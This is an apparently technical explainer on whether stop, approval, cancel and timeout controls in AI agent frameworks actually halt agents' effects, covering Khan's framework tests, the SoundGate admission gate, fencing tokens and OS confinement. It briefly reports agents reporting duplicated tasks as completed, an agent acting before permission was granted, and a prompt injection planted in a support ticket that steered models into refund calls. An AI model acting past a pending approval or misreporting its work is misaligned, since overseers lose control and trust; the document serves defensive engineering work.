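Developers have to avoid accidentally sharing tool processes between runs. Python 3.14 added two methods for ending stuck work in a process pool, `terminate_workers` and `kill_workers`, but both stop every worker in the pool. If all the shop's runs used one pool, killing the hung refund would also stop other customers' refunds in progress. The shop would need a separate pool for each run or a new process for each refund.

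## Do the stop controls in current agent frameworks do what their names say?

The account of cancel and kill so far relies mostly on documentation. In *Stop Means Stop*, a July 2026 preprint, Khan tested six open-source agent frameworks and found that none has stop controls that fully do what their names suggest. In the most serious failure, the framework can carry out one action while the run waits for a person to approve another from the same step.

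### Four things a stop should guarantee

Khan breaks the expected behavior into four clauses. A "gated" effect, such as a refund that needs a team leader's approval, is one the developer has placed under a stop control.

1. While the run waits for a decision, no gated effect happens.
2. A rejected effect never happens.
3. When a run resumes, each effect still happens at most once.
4. After the caller has seen a cancel or timeout, no further effect of the run lands.

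The €480 transfer broke the fourth clause. All four clauses only forbid things, so a run that waits forever for an approval satisfies them.

Khan argues that users can reasonably expect this unwritten contract to hold, citing LangGraph's documentation, which describes a way to "pause graph execution at specific points". That wording suggests that the whole workflow pauses. Khan also cites an issue that a maintainer opened about how LangGraph handles several approval requests at once. Khan describes the issue as tracking a defect, but it remains open as an enhancement, which suggests a missing feature more than a failure to behave as promised.

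### What the tests found

For each failure, Khan wrote the smallest workflow that could show it, replacing the model with ordinary functions so the tests involved no randomness. Each tool logged a line when its effect would have happened. Khan decided beforehand which sequence of events would count as a failure, and got the same verdicts in at least three separate environments.

Tests like these can show that a failure exists in a particular version, but not how often users run into it. They are also the work of one independent researcher, Khan, who has some interest in finding failures because the preprint proposes a remedy, a gate outside the framework that must admit every effect. However, the tests don't need a paid model, so other people could check them cheaply.

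| Framework and version | Does another action run during an approval pause? | Does an effect repeat on resume? | Does an effect land after a cancel? | Does an effect land after a timeout? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes from a worker thread, no from async code | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows (core 0.14.23) | Yes | No | Yes from a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | No | Yes from a worker thread, no from async code | Yes |
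| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | Yes from a worker thread, no from async code | No from async code; the SDK rejects a timeout on a synchronous tool |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | It has no approval step before an action | Not tested | Yes from a worker thread | It lands first, and the caller sees the timeout afterwards |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes, even from async code | Yes |

CrewAI asks for human feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no approval pause to test. The other five implementations failed the approval test. They represent four independent designs, because LangGraph.js is the JavaScript version of LangGraph. Khan also recorded whether a rejection came too late, but that result follows from the first column, because a rejection can't prevent an action that already happened during the pause.

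### The refund waits and the e-mail goes out

Suppose the shop requires approval for large refunds but not for e-mails. In one reply, the model requests a €480 refund and an e-mail telling the customer that the money is on its way. The framework starts both calls in the same step. The refund call pauses and sends an approval request to the team leader's phone, while the e-mail tool sends its message to the mail server. The team leader sees that the amount is wrong and taps "Reject". This stops the refund, but the customer has already read that she will receive €480.

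Khan calls this a sibling leak because the two calls belong to the same step. The approval request suspends its own branch and leaves the other running.

A randomized test of LangGraph shows where the pause applies. LangGraph organizes a workflow as a graph of small functions called nodes and runs all ready nodes in the same round. Khan generated 1,000 workflows of three to eight nodes. Each workflow had one approval request and one to three actions that had effects.

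| Position of the action | Ran during the pause |
|---|---|
| On another branch, in the same round as the approval request | 577 of 577 |
| On another branch, in a later round | 0 of 331 |
| Behind the approval request | 0 of 363 |

LangGraph finishes the current round before it stops and returns control to anyone who could answer the approval request, so a faster operator couldn't have prevented any of the 577 effects. Khan also varied the pause from zero to two seconds, and the other action ran every time. In a separate demonstration, a real web request reached its destination 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

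The last row of the table shows that LangGraph held every action that sat behind the approval request, so in the shop it would hold the refund. Khan argues that an operator who requires approval for a refund expects the refund to wait, and that the leak violates this expectation. The tests support only the narrower complaint that the rest of the run doesn't wait. A maintainer could fairly reply that the shop never asked for approval of the e-mail.

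I think that reply is right about the code, but the shop's mistake is easy to make. An e-mail tool looks harmless, yet it can do harm if its message depends on a refund that someone might reject.

The shop could require approval for both tools, but according to the maintainer's issue, a LangGraph node with two open approval requests runs again after someone answers only one of them.

Running the calls one at a time is simpler but slower. The agent that comes with τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, keeps only the first tool call in each reply. Anthropic's kit, which Khan did not test, runs calls that change something one at a time, so the e-mail would wait if the refund came first in the reply. If the e-mail came first, it could still go out before the leader saw the request.

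A report on Google's developer forum, *Agent EXECUTING TOOL CALLS within the same turn as permission requests*, describes an apparently similar case. An agent in Antigravity asked for permission to change code and began making the changes before the user could answer. The agent appears to have asked in ordinary text, without an approval request from the runtime, so the run may never have paused. The report is unverified, and its explanation seems to come from the agent.

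### Effects that happen twice

Suppose one node e-mails the customer that a colleague is reviewing her refund, then asks the team leader for approval. When the leader approves, LangGraph runs the node again from its first line, and the customer gets a second e-mail. If the node made a payment instead of sending an e-mail, the shop would pay twice.

LangGraph's documentation describes this behavior, so a developer can plan for it by putting the effect after the approval request or in a separate node. In Khan's 1,000 random workflows, the node containing the approval request ran again every time, but effects that had finished in other nodes didn't repeat.

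LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's SDK passed this test because they keep a record of completed work. However, the test covered only one way of resuming a run. A follow-up preprint, *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026), found or documented repeats in other situations:

- LlamaIndex Workflows replays the beginning of a step that stops partway to wait for an event. Its documentation tells developers to make the earlier work "safe to re-execute".
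- CrewAI 1.15.2 repeats completed work after restoring a checkpoint, although its documentation says that it won't.
- LangGraph 1.2.9 repeats work it had already recorded if someone kills the process with SIGKILL.

The follow-up also tested several processes resuming the same paused run at once. In 36 of 40 conditions, every process carried out the approved action. If two of the shop's servers received the same approval from the leader, they could refund the customer twice.

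Other researchers have found the same kind of problem. *ACRFence* (2026) surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that guarantees a tool's effect will happen only once. It also reports that a LangGraph maintainer confirmed the repeated execution and called it architecturally difficult to fix. A live model can make the repeat harder to catch. In one of the paper's examples, an agent retries a bank transfer after a restore and generates a new reference number, so the bank accepts the retry as a new transaction.

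Newer models also repeat actions for reasons unrelated to resuming. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), GPT-6 Sol produced duplicates in 20% of test episodes that contained a fault, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 23%. In one of the study's experiments, 1,279 episodes produced at least one duplicate, and the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of them. An operator who read only the agent's report would usually have had no reason to check for duplicates.

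### Effects that land after a cancel

In the cancellation test, the caller cancels a run while a tool is making a blocking call on a worker thread. In all five Python frameworks, the caller received the cancellation, but the tool's effect still occurred afterwards. This is expected, because Python cannot stop a running thread.

LangGraph, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's SDK did cancel an async version of the tool cleanly. So two refund tools that do the same job can respond differently to the same Stop button, depending on which network library their developers chose, and the operator can't see this difference on the screen.

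LangGraph.js failed even with async code. It acknowledged the abort signal, which interrupts nothing by itself, and the effect landed later.

Khan ranks late effects below the sibling leak because each one involves a single action that was already in progress.

### Four ways to handle a timeout

The frameworks differ most in how they handle timeouts. The tested versions of LangGraph and Microsoft's framework have no time limit for a whole run, so Khan set one in the surrounding Python code. In both cases, the caller saw a timeout and the effect occurred afterwards. These results are weaker evidence about the frameworks than the other tests, because the deadline was set outside the frameworks. The effect also occurred after the timeout in LangGraph.js, but not in LlamaIndex Workflows.

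OpenAI's SDK cleanly cancels async tools that exceed their time limit. If a developer sets a time limit on a synchronous tool, the SDK raises an error when the program creates the tool. The developer then has to rewrite the tool or do without the limit, but finds out before the tool runs. This check covers only timeouts. A caller can still cancel a run while a synchronous tool is working, and the tool then takes effect after the cancellation.

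CrewAI makes the caller wait until the running action finishes before it reports a timeout. If the shop sets a limit of 10 seconds and a refund takes 40, CrewAI reports the timeout after about 40 seconds, when the refund has already gone through. This technically satisfies the fourth clause, because nothing takes effect after the caller sees the timeout. But the limit neither prevents the refund nor returns control to the caller on time, so Khan lists it as a separate kind of failure.

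### The same tests on Temporal

Temporal records each completed activity and uses the record to recover after a crash, so a team might move its agent there to avoid these problems. Khan ran the four kinds of test on Temporal server 1.31.2 and turned off automatic retries so that they couldn't cause a repeat.

| Test | Result on Temporal |
|---|---|
| Another activity during an approval wait | It ran before the decision |
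| Resume after a forced replay of the full history | The earlier effect happened only once |
| Cancel during a blocking activity | The effect landed late without heartbeats, but not with them |
| Timeout during an activity | The effect landed after the caller saw the timeout |

Temporal therefore solved the problem of repeated effects but not the others. Khan does not count these results as broken expectations, because Temporal's documentation does not suggest that waiting for a signal in one branch will pause the others, and it states that activities have to cooperate with a cancel. A team that moves to Temporal for safer approvals would still need to design the pause.

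### How often a real model triggers the leak

The sibling leak can only occur if the model requests two actions in the same reply. To measure how often models do this, Khan wrote ten tasks, each with one risky tool and two read-only tools. Each model attempted each task 100 times, and Khan counted the replies that combined the risky call with at least one read.

Khan then took the three tasks that produced the most combinations and ran four models on them with a real LangGraph workflow.

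| Model | Combined a risky call with a read, ten tasks | Risky action ran during the pause, three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 26 of 300 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | Not run |
| DeepSeek (V4-flash, then deepseek-chat) | 0% | 0 of 300 |

In total, the risky action ran during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, including every run in which the model had combined the calls. GPT-4o gave similar results on two other frameworks, with 121 of 300 runs on LlamaIndex Workflows and 143 of 300 on LangGraph.js.

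These figures are easy to misread because the replies Khan counted differ from the workflow Khan built. The workflow puts the approval request on one branch and the risky action on the other, but in the replies, the risky call is the one that would need approval, and the call next to it is a harmless read. If the shop required approval for refunds and the model requested a refund and an order lookup together, the refund would wait while the lookup ran.

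The 215 runs therefore show how often these models combined calls on three selected tasks, not how often an approval request would fail to hold a refund. The perfect link between combined calls and leaks results largely from the workflow's design, and Khan concedes that it is close to what one would predict from the earlier tests.

How a model is accessed can also distort the rates. Khan first reached all five model families through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama almost never combined calls in that setup. But they also never combined two harmless reads in 90 trials, so caution about the risky tool couldn't explain why they kept calls separate. When Khan used a more direct connection, Llama combined the calls in 64 of 769 usable runs.

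### Ordinary tasks and pairs of risky actions

However, when Khan tested GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, which Khan did not write, the models mostly gathered information first and then acted one step at a time. Of 71 batches of tool calls that included a risky action, none also included a harmless read. With a sample of that size, the true rate of such mixed batches could still be as high as about 4%.

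A batch with two risky actions is more dangerous than one with a risky action and a read, because the approval may cover only one of the risky actions. GPT-4o requested two or more risky actions in 9 of its 52 batches, and Claude never did. The GPT-4o figure is probably the most useful one for the shop, although it comes from a small sample and an old model.

Whether a model requests several actions in one reply seems to depend heavily on the task. Khan also gave GPT-4o five jobs that each called for two actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team. The model requested both actions in the same reply in all 500 runs. Jobs like these are common in τ-bench, where the reference solutions need at least two changes in 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks. Issuing a refund and then sending a confirmation e-mail also takes two actions.

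An attacker can also try to produce the combination. Khan put a refund instruction in a support ticket and ran four models on it 100 times each. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside lookups in 95 runs, Llama in 19, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. The workflow again put the approval on the other branch, so these numbers measure how easily the ticket steered each model, not how well an approval on the refund would have worked.

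Newer models have replaced most of those in the study and may combine calls more or less often. The framework tests involve no model, so this change doesn't affect them, but each result applies only to the framework version Khan tested.

### Reports from users and responses from maintainers

Khan searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found 13 incidents that directly showed one of these failures, all in LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six involved repeated work on resume, five involved parallel approval requests and two involved cancellation. Khan treats them as proof that users run into these problems, but not as an estimate of how often, because most came from the project with the largest tracker.

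None of the 13 reports describes a sibling leak, in which one action runs while someone is deciding whether to approve another. The five reports about parallel approvals concern requests that the framework mixed up or failed to track. Users might not notice a sibling leak, or might blame the tool, but the evidence that it happens comes from Khan's own experiments.

LlamaIndex passed Khan's timeout test, but in one of the cancellation reports, a LlamaIndex user described a handler that kept running to completion after its run was cancelled or timed out. The user may have had a different version or a tool that worked differently, so a "No" in the results table is not a guarantee for every tool.

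Maintainers have fixed some related faults. LangGraph's developers merged a partial fix for single approval requests and closed three bugs in the routing of parallel requests in January 2026. Khan's follow-up found that two faults from LangGraph's 1.1 releases were gone in version 1.2.9. But in all five releases tested, from 1.0.5 to 1.2.9, if someone returned to a saved approval request and gave a different answer, LangGraph stored the new answer but never used it.

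The follow-up is by the same author, so it doesn't independently confirm the sibling leak. Several other developers did reproduce a separate LangGraph fault that Khan reported, in which a crash during saving can cause an effect to repeat.

*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) tested built-in controls on a different problem, a faulty result that other agents have already read. It compared LangGraph with A2A, a protocol that agents use to give each other tasks. The built-in controls either contained at most a third of the faults or preserved at most 16% of the work without redoing it. Like Khan's, the paper was presenting its own alternative. The results give a second reason to doubt that stopping one branch of a run will contain what it has started, though they don't confirm the sibling leak either.

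## How can actions be kept from taking effect after a stop?

The shop cannot end a stuck Python thread without killing its process, but it can keep the thread's refund from reaching the payment service. It puts a component between its tools and outside systems, and every effect needs that component's permission. After a stop, the component refuses permission, so the thread can no longer pay anyone even if it keeps running.

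Khan built such a component, SoundGate, to fix the failures found in the framework tests. It is an admission gate that runs as a separate program. A short wrapper around each tool submits the planned effect to the gate and carries it out only if the gate returns "release".

### Why an approval pause needs more than a paused branch

Khan supports this design with an argument about approval pauses. It makes two assumptions:

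- Several branches of one step can run at the same time, and each can have effects without waiting for the others.
- An approval request pauses only its own branch, and nobody can answer it until the framework returns control to the calling program.

Suppose the refund is waiting for approval on one branch while the e-mail tool runs on another. Khan argues that one of three things must then be true:

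1. The effects wait in line. The framework holds the e-mail until someone decides on the refund, so actions with effects no longer run in parallel.
2. The e-mail leaks during the pause.
3. A component outside the step's schedule admits each effect, and it holds the e-mail until there is a decision.

The proof is by cases. If nothing delays the e-mail until the decision, it can go out early. If the step's own schedule delays it, the effects are queued. Otherwise the delay comes from outside the schedule, which is the third case.

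Khan's argument works with one correction. Khan claims that one of the three outcomes holds in every run, but without a delay the proof shows only that the e-mail *can* go out early, since a slow e-mail tool might finish after the decision. The corrected conclusion is that, under the two assumptions, a framework with neither a queue nor an admission component can leak.

Khan accepts that a framework could build the admission component itself, so this conclusion doesn't show that anyone needs SoundGate. Placing the component outside the framework is an engineering choice. The argument also covers only approval pauses. For cancels and timeouts, the case for a gate is that some running code cannot be ended in time.

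### The order of checks

Each effect has a run identifier and a key, which is a name for that particular effect, such as `refund:order-318`. The gate's logic, slightly simplified, is:

```
submit(run, key, needs_approval):
    if run is canceled:            answer "refused: canceled"
    if (run, key) is released:     answer "refused: duplicate"
    if (run, key) is rejected:     answer "refused: rejected"
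    if needs_approval or (run, key) is already held:
        hold (run, key);           answer "held"
    mark (run, key) as released;   answer "release"
```

decide(run, key, approved):
    if run is canceled:            answer "refused: canceled"
    if (run, key) is released:     answer "refused: duplicate"
    if (run, key) is not held:     answer "refused"
    remove the hold
    if approved: mark (run, key) as released;  answer "release"
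    otherwise:   mark (run, key) as rejected;  answer "refused: rejected"

cancel(run):
    mark run as canceled
    drop every effect held for run
```

The gate checks for cancellation first, so it releases no further actions from a canceled run, whatever else it has recorded about that run. It checks for duplicates before checking for approval, so the team leader doesn't get a second request to approve a refund that has already gone out.

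The check for an existing hold fixes a bug that Khan found through random testing. In an early version, a tool could resubmit a held refund and mark it as needing no approval. The gate released the refund but kept the old hold, so a later approval released the refund again. Khan's text describes the fix, but the published pseudocode omits the check.

The table shows what happens to the €480 refund and its confirmation e-mail at the gate. The shop has marked both as needing approval. The times are invented.

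| Seconds | What happens | The gate's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The refund tool submits the €480 refund | Held |
| 2 | The e-mail tool submits the confirmation | Held |
| 40 | The team leader rejects the refund | Refused: rejected |
| 45 | The runtime repeats the step and submits the refund again | Refused: rejected |
| 50 | The operator cancels the run | The gate drops the held e-mail |
| 70 | A leftover worker thread submits the e-mail again | Refused: canceled |

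No money moves and the customer gets no e-mail, even though the thread was still running 20 seconds after the cancel.

This result depends on how the shop marked the e-mail. If the shop had marked it as needing no approval, the gate would have released it at two seconds, while the refund was still on hold. Khan describes a component that holds effects while the run is paused, but SoundGate's rules don't record whether a run is paused and hold only the effects that a developer has marked as needing approval. In Khan's replay of the leak, the gate held both actions and someone rejected both.

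A shop that wants a pause to cover everything could add a rule that holds all of a run's effects while any decision is open. This would delay some harmless messages, and it still would not hold an e-mail submitted just before the refund.

### Who names the effect

The gate can recognize a repeated refund only if the repeat has the same key. Khan describes three ways to create keys, and they behave differently when the model corrects a mistake.

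| Source of the key | The runtime repeats the same refund | The model requests €48 after the leader rejects €480 |
|---|---|---|
| A name the developer writes, such as `refund:order-318` | Refused | Refused, because the key is the same |
| A hash computed from the tool's arguments | Refused if the arguments are identical | Held for approval under a new key |
| The framework's identifier for the tool call | Refused only if the framework reuses the identifier | Held for approval, if the new call has a new identifier |

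Khan's own integrations use names written by the developer. With the name in the table, a rejection would block the correct refund for the rest of the run. Adding the amount to the name would prevent that, but the gate would then treat refunds of €48 and €47 for the same lamp as separate effects.

If a key is too general, the gate blocks legitimate work. For example, if an order contains two broken lamps and both refunds use the order number as their key, the gate blocks the second as a duplicate. The customer doesn't get the second refund, but the error is at least visible.

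Using a fresh key for every attempt is more dangerous, because the gate can no longer detect repeats and the customer would be paid twice. A live model can cause this by changing an argument when it retries, as in the bank transfer with a new reference number. Khan describes both mistakes as failing safely because the gate never releases the same run and key twice, but that guarantee doesn't cover a repeat under a new key.

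Keys also apply only within one run. If the customer complains twice and the shop starts two runs, the gate will release a refund in each. A check in the payment service could catch the second refund if both runs send the service the same reference.

### Leases and fencing tokens

Engineers who build distributed systems face a similar problem when a program loses its right to act but hasn't yet noticed. They often give a program a lease, which is a lock that expires after a set time. Kleppmann (2016), in a critique of a locking method for the Redis database, describes how a lease can fail:

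1. Client 1 gets a lease to change a file, then freezes, perhaps while its language runtime clears unused memory.
2. The lease expires, and client 2 gets a new one and writes to the file.
3. Client 1 wakes up, still treats its lease as valid, and overwrites client 2's work.

Checking the lease just before writing doesn't help, because client 1 could freeze between the check and the write. The network can also delay a request that client 1 sent in time. Kleppmann cites a GitHub incident in which packets arrived about 90 seconds late.

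The solution is a fencing token, a number that increases with each new lease. Client 1 has token 33 and client 2 has token 34, and each sends its token with every write. Once the storage server has processed a write with token 34, it refuses writes with token 33. Because the storage server does the check, it no longer matters how long client 1 was frozen. The developers of etcd, a database often used for such locks, provide a small demonstration of the problem and this solution.

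Khan compares SoundGate's cancel check to a fencing token, but SoundGate checks before it releases an action to the tool, while a fencing token is checked by the system that receives the request. Suppose the gate releases a refund at 49 seconds, the refund tool freezes before sending it, and the operator cancels at 50 seconds. When the tool resumes at 80 seconds, it sends the refund, because the gate has already released it. Checking a lease just before acting is unsafe for the same reason.

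Khan acknowledges that the gate cannot recall an effect it has already released. Khan's claim that no late effect can land after the caller has seen the stop therefore holds only for effects the gate had not yet released. After a cancel, the gate should list the releases whose outcome is unknown, so that the operator's screen doesn't show a clean stop.

The shop could close the gap by giving each run a numbered token and having its order database reject writes with out-of-date tokens. However, Kleppmann's storage server rejects token 33 only because it has already received 34. If an operator stops a run without starting a replacement, no write with a higher number arrives, so the stop command has to send a higher number to the database.

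The shop can't add this check to a payment service that another company runs. Revoking the run's credentials can have a similar effect if the service checks them on every request. The gate could instead send the payment itself, so the tool never has a release that it could act on after a stop. A request could still be in transit when the operator cancels, but the gate would have a record of sending it.

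### What has to pass through the gate

A gate can stop only the effects that reach it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out this condition for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The study describes a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what it is allowed to do. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

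- It must be tamper-proof, because a user who can change the check can remove it.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standards.
- It must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely, since otherwise nobody can be sure that it works in every case.

Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended this check while working on the program's behalf. The operating system could not serve as the check either, because it and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyze completely.

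SoundGate meets the size requirement fairly well. It is harder to tamper with than code inside the framework because it runs in its own process and accepts only approvals signed with a secret key. Someone who steals the key can still approve anything. To ensure that the system always invokes the gate, the organization deploying it has to put the wrapper around every tool that has effects.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) instead places the check where the agent calls its tools, so a rule can take into account which model reply led to an action and who approved it. *Kairos* (2026) argues that a monitor at this point sees only the actions an agent declares. For example, it could see a single shell call while the script run by that call sends 40 refunds. *Kairos* therefore checks all input and output at the edge of an isolated environment.

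*AgentBouncer* (2026) also works below the tool call and checks the requests that a tool makes to the operating system. When its preset profile doesn't cover a request, a language model decides whether to allow it. This lets the agent do useful work that nobody anticipated, but people can't completely analyze and test a language model. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies Anderson's requirements to every tool call and keeps models out of the decision. That seems better for a stop, because refusing a canceled run doesn't require judgment.

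### How the operating system can enforce the route

Khan's Python wrapper is only 22 lines long and requires no change to the frameworks' source code. Finding every tool that needs it is harder. Khan provides a program that searches code for direct calls to known tools, but it misses calls chosen at run time. Some models also generate names of tools that don't exist. If the runtime passes unknown names to a general-purpose handler, that handler also lets calls bypass the gate.

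The operating system can block these routes by confining the tool's process. Khan tested four Linux mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A network namespace with only a local connection | All traffic to the outside | Files, local messages between programs, shared memory |
| eBPF rules on the tool's control group | Network connections and messages to any address except the gate's | The same channels |
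| A seccomp filter on requests to the kernel | File writes, local sockets and shared memory, in Khan's test | Whatever the filter allows |
| A Landlock rule | File writes outside the tool's own folder | Channels other than files |

Files matter because another program may act on them. If the shop's accounting system pays every refund it finds in a shared folder, a tool can cause a payment by writing a file there. In Khan's test, an unconfined tool got through on all three channels that the seccomp filter covers, and a confined tool got through on none.

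Confinement makes a forgotten wrapper much less harmful. The unwrapped tool's first attempt to connect fails with an error, and a developer has to fix the problem before the tool works. Without confinement, the tool would send refunds, bypassing the gate.

However, a tool that can reach only the gate can't reach the payment service, even after a release. This problem didn't arise in Khan's confined tests because the scripted tools needed no outside connection. In the shop, the gate or a proxy next to it would have to send the payment. This would take more work to build, but it would also close the gap between the release and the request.

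A tool could still escape through a flaw in the kernel, and a carelessly written filter could leave a channel open. Khan has not built or tested equivalents for Windows or macOS.

### What the gate costs and how Khan checked it

The gate adds little delay to each action. Khan ran 20 retail tasks from τ-bench with and without the gate, using GPT-4o as the agent and approving every write immediately. The gate released all 20 writes that the agent submitted and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each. The tasks took about 37 seconds either way. On eight tasks, the agent succeeded in only one of the two runs, which Khan attributes to randomness in the models because the gate refused nothing.

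A gate that loses its records in a crash could release a refund twice or let a canceled run continue. To prevent this, SoundGate's durable mode saves each release and cancellation to disk before it responds. On Khan's workstation, it handled 11,984 durable requests a second from 128 concurrent clients but only 124 a second from a single client, because each request had to wait about 10 milliseconds for the disk. The 1.1-millisecond figure therefore probably comes from a gate without the durable log. Either delay is negligible for a refund that needs a person's approval.

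Khan describes the gate's logic as mechanically verified. The verification covers a mathematical model of that logic, and the evidence for the program itself is weaker.

| What Khan checked | Method | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The rules, with one request at a time | Machine-checked proof | Proof about the model |
| The rules, with overlapping requests | A search of about 75 million states, and a proof for any number of runs and keys | Proof about the model |
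| Whether the program matches the model | 12 million random operations with no differences | Testing |
| The program, with two threads competing | A search of every ordering in three small cases | Complete for those cases only |
| The wrapper, the network code and the operating system | Attack and failure tests | Testing |

The state search also found a bug. If someone rejected a refund that the gate had already released, the gate recorded it as both released and rejected. Finding this bug is a good sign for the method, but none of the proofs show that a deployment sends every effect through the gate.

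*Agenra* (2026), another system with a verified core for authorizing agents' actions, has similar limits. It checks that an approval exists and that the agent uses it up, but not whether the reviewer made the right decision. It also depends on correct behavior from the code that passes calls to the core and from the outside tools.

### Effects that have already happened

If the payment service has already sent the €480, refusing later requests doesn't bring it back, so the shop has to compensate, for example with a reversal. Databases have long used compensation for multi-step jobs, in a pattern called a saga. Each step has a matching action that offsets it, and if a later step fails, the system runs those actions for the steps already completed.

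Khan discusses Atomix, a system that adds transactions to agents' tool calls. It delays the effects it can hold back and, if the work fails, compensates for those that have already happened. Atomix does more than SoundGate, but it requires a model of each resource and a way to reverse each action.

*Kairos* similarly distinguishes changes to stored data, which a monitor can prepare privately and discard later, from effects on outside parties, which become irreversible once the message is sent. When the monitor refuses an effect it has held back, it also has to tell the agent, which might otherwise continue as if, for example, a refund had gone through.

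Some actions have several phases. A payment service may reserve money and then capture it, and the gate treats these as separate effects. If the leader approves the reservation but rejects the capture, the reservation stays in place until someone removes it.

The shop also has to decide which run performs the compensation. Under SoundGate's rules, a canceled run can't get another release, so the gate would reject a reversal submitted under the same run. The operator would have to start a separate recovery run with its own approvals. This is inconvenient, but it prevents the agent that made the mistake from improvising a repair after someone stopped it.

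### When the gate fails

If the gate is unavailable, the wrapper refuses every effect. This is the right default for refunds, but it also blocks legitimate work. At 1,000 runs a day, a ten-minute outage would affect about seven customers in the shop. A damaged log can cause a longer outage. SoundGate won't start if it finds corruption anywhere except in the last record, because starting with an incomplete log could make canceled runs active again.

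Running several copies shortens an outage. Khan ran three copies on one machine and killed the one in charge. Another took over within 1.9 seconds and still refused a refund that the first had already released. But distance between copies slows each request. With a simulated 10-millisecond delay between them, a single client's request took about 21 milliseconds. The proofs also don't cover the code that coordinates the copies.

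An approval request that nobody answers can also block work. Khan tested a small program that rejects a held effect after a time limit, so the customer gets a refusal instead of waiting forever.

The gate can also keep an action it has released from taking effect. It records the release before the tool acts, so if the tool crashes in between, the gate will refuse the retry as a duplicate. If the action was a refund, the customer won't get the money. This is usually better than refunding twice, but someone has to compare the gate's log with the payment service's records to find the missing refunds.

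### The case for fixing the frameworks

A gate is needed because the frameworks' own controls are too weak, and it adds another program, a set of keys and a wrapper around every tool. It would be simpler for many users if those controls did what their names suggest. Anderson warned that if a system is not designed for security, there is "little chance that it can be made secure by retrofit".

A framework also has information that the gate lacks. It can record which runs are paused and which calls belong to the same step, so it could hold the e-mail without anyone marking it for approval. It could also give each call an identifier that stays the same after a resume, so developers wouldn't have to invent keys. Some of Khan's results show that better designs are practical. Three frameworks already avoided repeating completed work in the resume test, and OpenAI's SDK doesn't allow a time limit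 on a tool that it can't cancel.

Khan replies that fixes have to reach every framework a company uses and survive every update, whereas a company can add a gate on its own. Moving to another workflow system doesn't remove the need for a gate either, because Temporal also let another action run during an approval wait. Khan recommends such systems for new projects but says moving an existing agent to one means rewriting how it runs.

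The two approaches handle different failures, so a team whose agents have dangerous tools has reason to use both. The framework is better for pausing a whole step and withdrawing open approval requests. But it often shares a process with its tools and can't stop a thread that is already running. For actions such as payments, the final check should therefore run outside that process, as close as possible to the payment service.

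## How does a stop reach helper agents, remote services and credentials?

Killing a run's control group ends its local processes, and a gate blocks any effects the run submits later. Neither recalls work that the run has already handed to another machine. For example, a courier company's agent that has accepted a job from the shop can finish it without further contact from the shop.

### What survives when the main process dies

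Suppose the shop uses more than one agent to recall 40 faulty lamps. The main agent splits the refunds between two helper agents, each with its own loop and conversation. One helper runs in the main agent's control group and the other runs on a second server. The main agent also asks a courier company's agent to collect the old lamps and a remote tool server to prepare 40 return labels. At 15:00 the operator notices that the refunds are wrong, and the supervisor kills the main agent's control group.

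| Work in progress | What happens after the kill | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Helper in the same control group | It dies with the main agent | The same kill |
| Helper on the second server | It continues to issue refunds | A cancel or kill on that server |
| Refund jobs in the shop's own queue | The next free worker picks them up | Pausing the queue or deleting the jobs |
| A scheduled restart or automatic retry | It starts the run again | Disabling it before the kill |
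| A model request at the provider | The provider may finish writing the reply | The provider's cancel call, if one exists for this request |
| The label job on the tool server | It may stop or continue, depending on how the server accepted it | A cancel that the server honors |
| The courier's collection | It continues | A cancel that the courier's agent honors |
| A refund that the payment service has accepted | The money goes out | Usually nothing, though a reversal may recover the money |

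Killing an agent can cause its job to run again, because many job queues give a job to another worker if the first one dies before confirming that the job is finished. A kill in the middle of a refund can therefore cause a second attempt on another server.

The model request is usually the least dangerous item. Once the shop's runtime has stopped, it can't run the tool calls in the reply, so the shop loses only the price of the text. But if the provider also runs tools on its own servers, those tools can still have effects after the runtime stops.

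### How a cancel crosses the network

Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) gives the current rules for calls to tool servers. Its separate *Tasks* extension covers tool calls that continue in the background. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* covers work given to other agents, and OpenAI's *Cancel a response* covers model requests sent to that provider.

| Cancel | Must the receiver stop the work? | Can it refuse? | What if the work has already finished? |
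|---|---|---|---|
| MCP notice for a tool call | No, but it should | Yes, if it cannot cancel the request | It may ignore the notice |
| MCP `tasks/cancel` | No, it only has to acknowledge the request | Yes | The task can end as "completed" |
| A2A `CancelTask` | It attempts to, without a guarantee | Yes, with an error | It returns an error |
| OpenAI's cancel call | The call is meant to end the response | It works only for background requests | A repeated cancel returns the final response |

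How a runtime cancels an ordinary MCP tool call depends on the connection. If the tool server is a local program that communicates through standard input and output, the runtime must send a cancellation notice with the request's ID. If the server is remote, the runtime closes the stream that would carry the answer, and the server must treat the disconnection as a cancellation. Killing the runtime also closes its connections, so the kill itself can cancel the call. But a brief network failure can also cancel a call that nobody wanted to stop, such as a refund.

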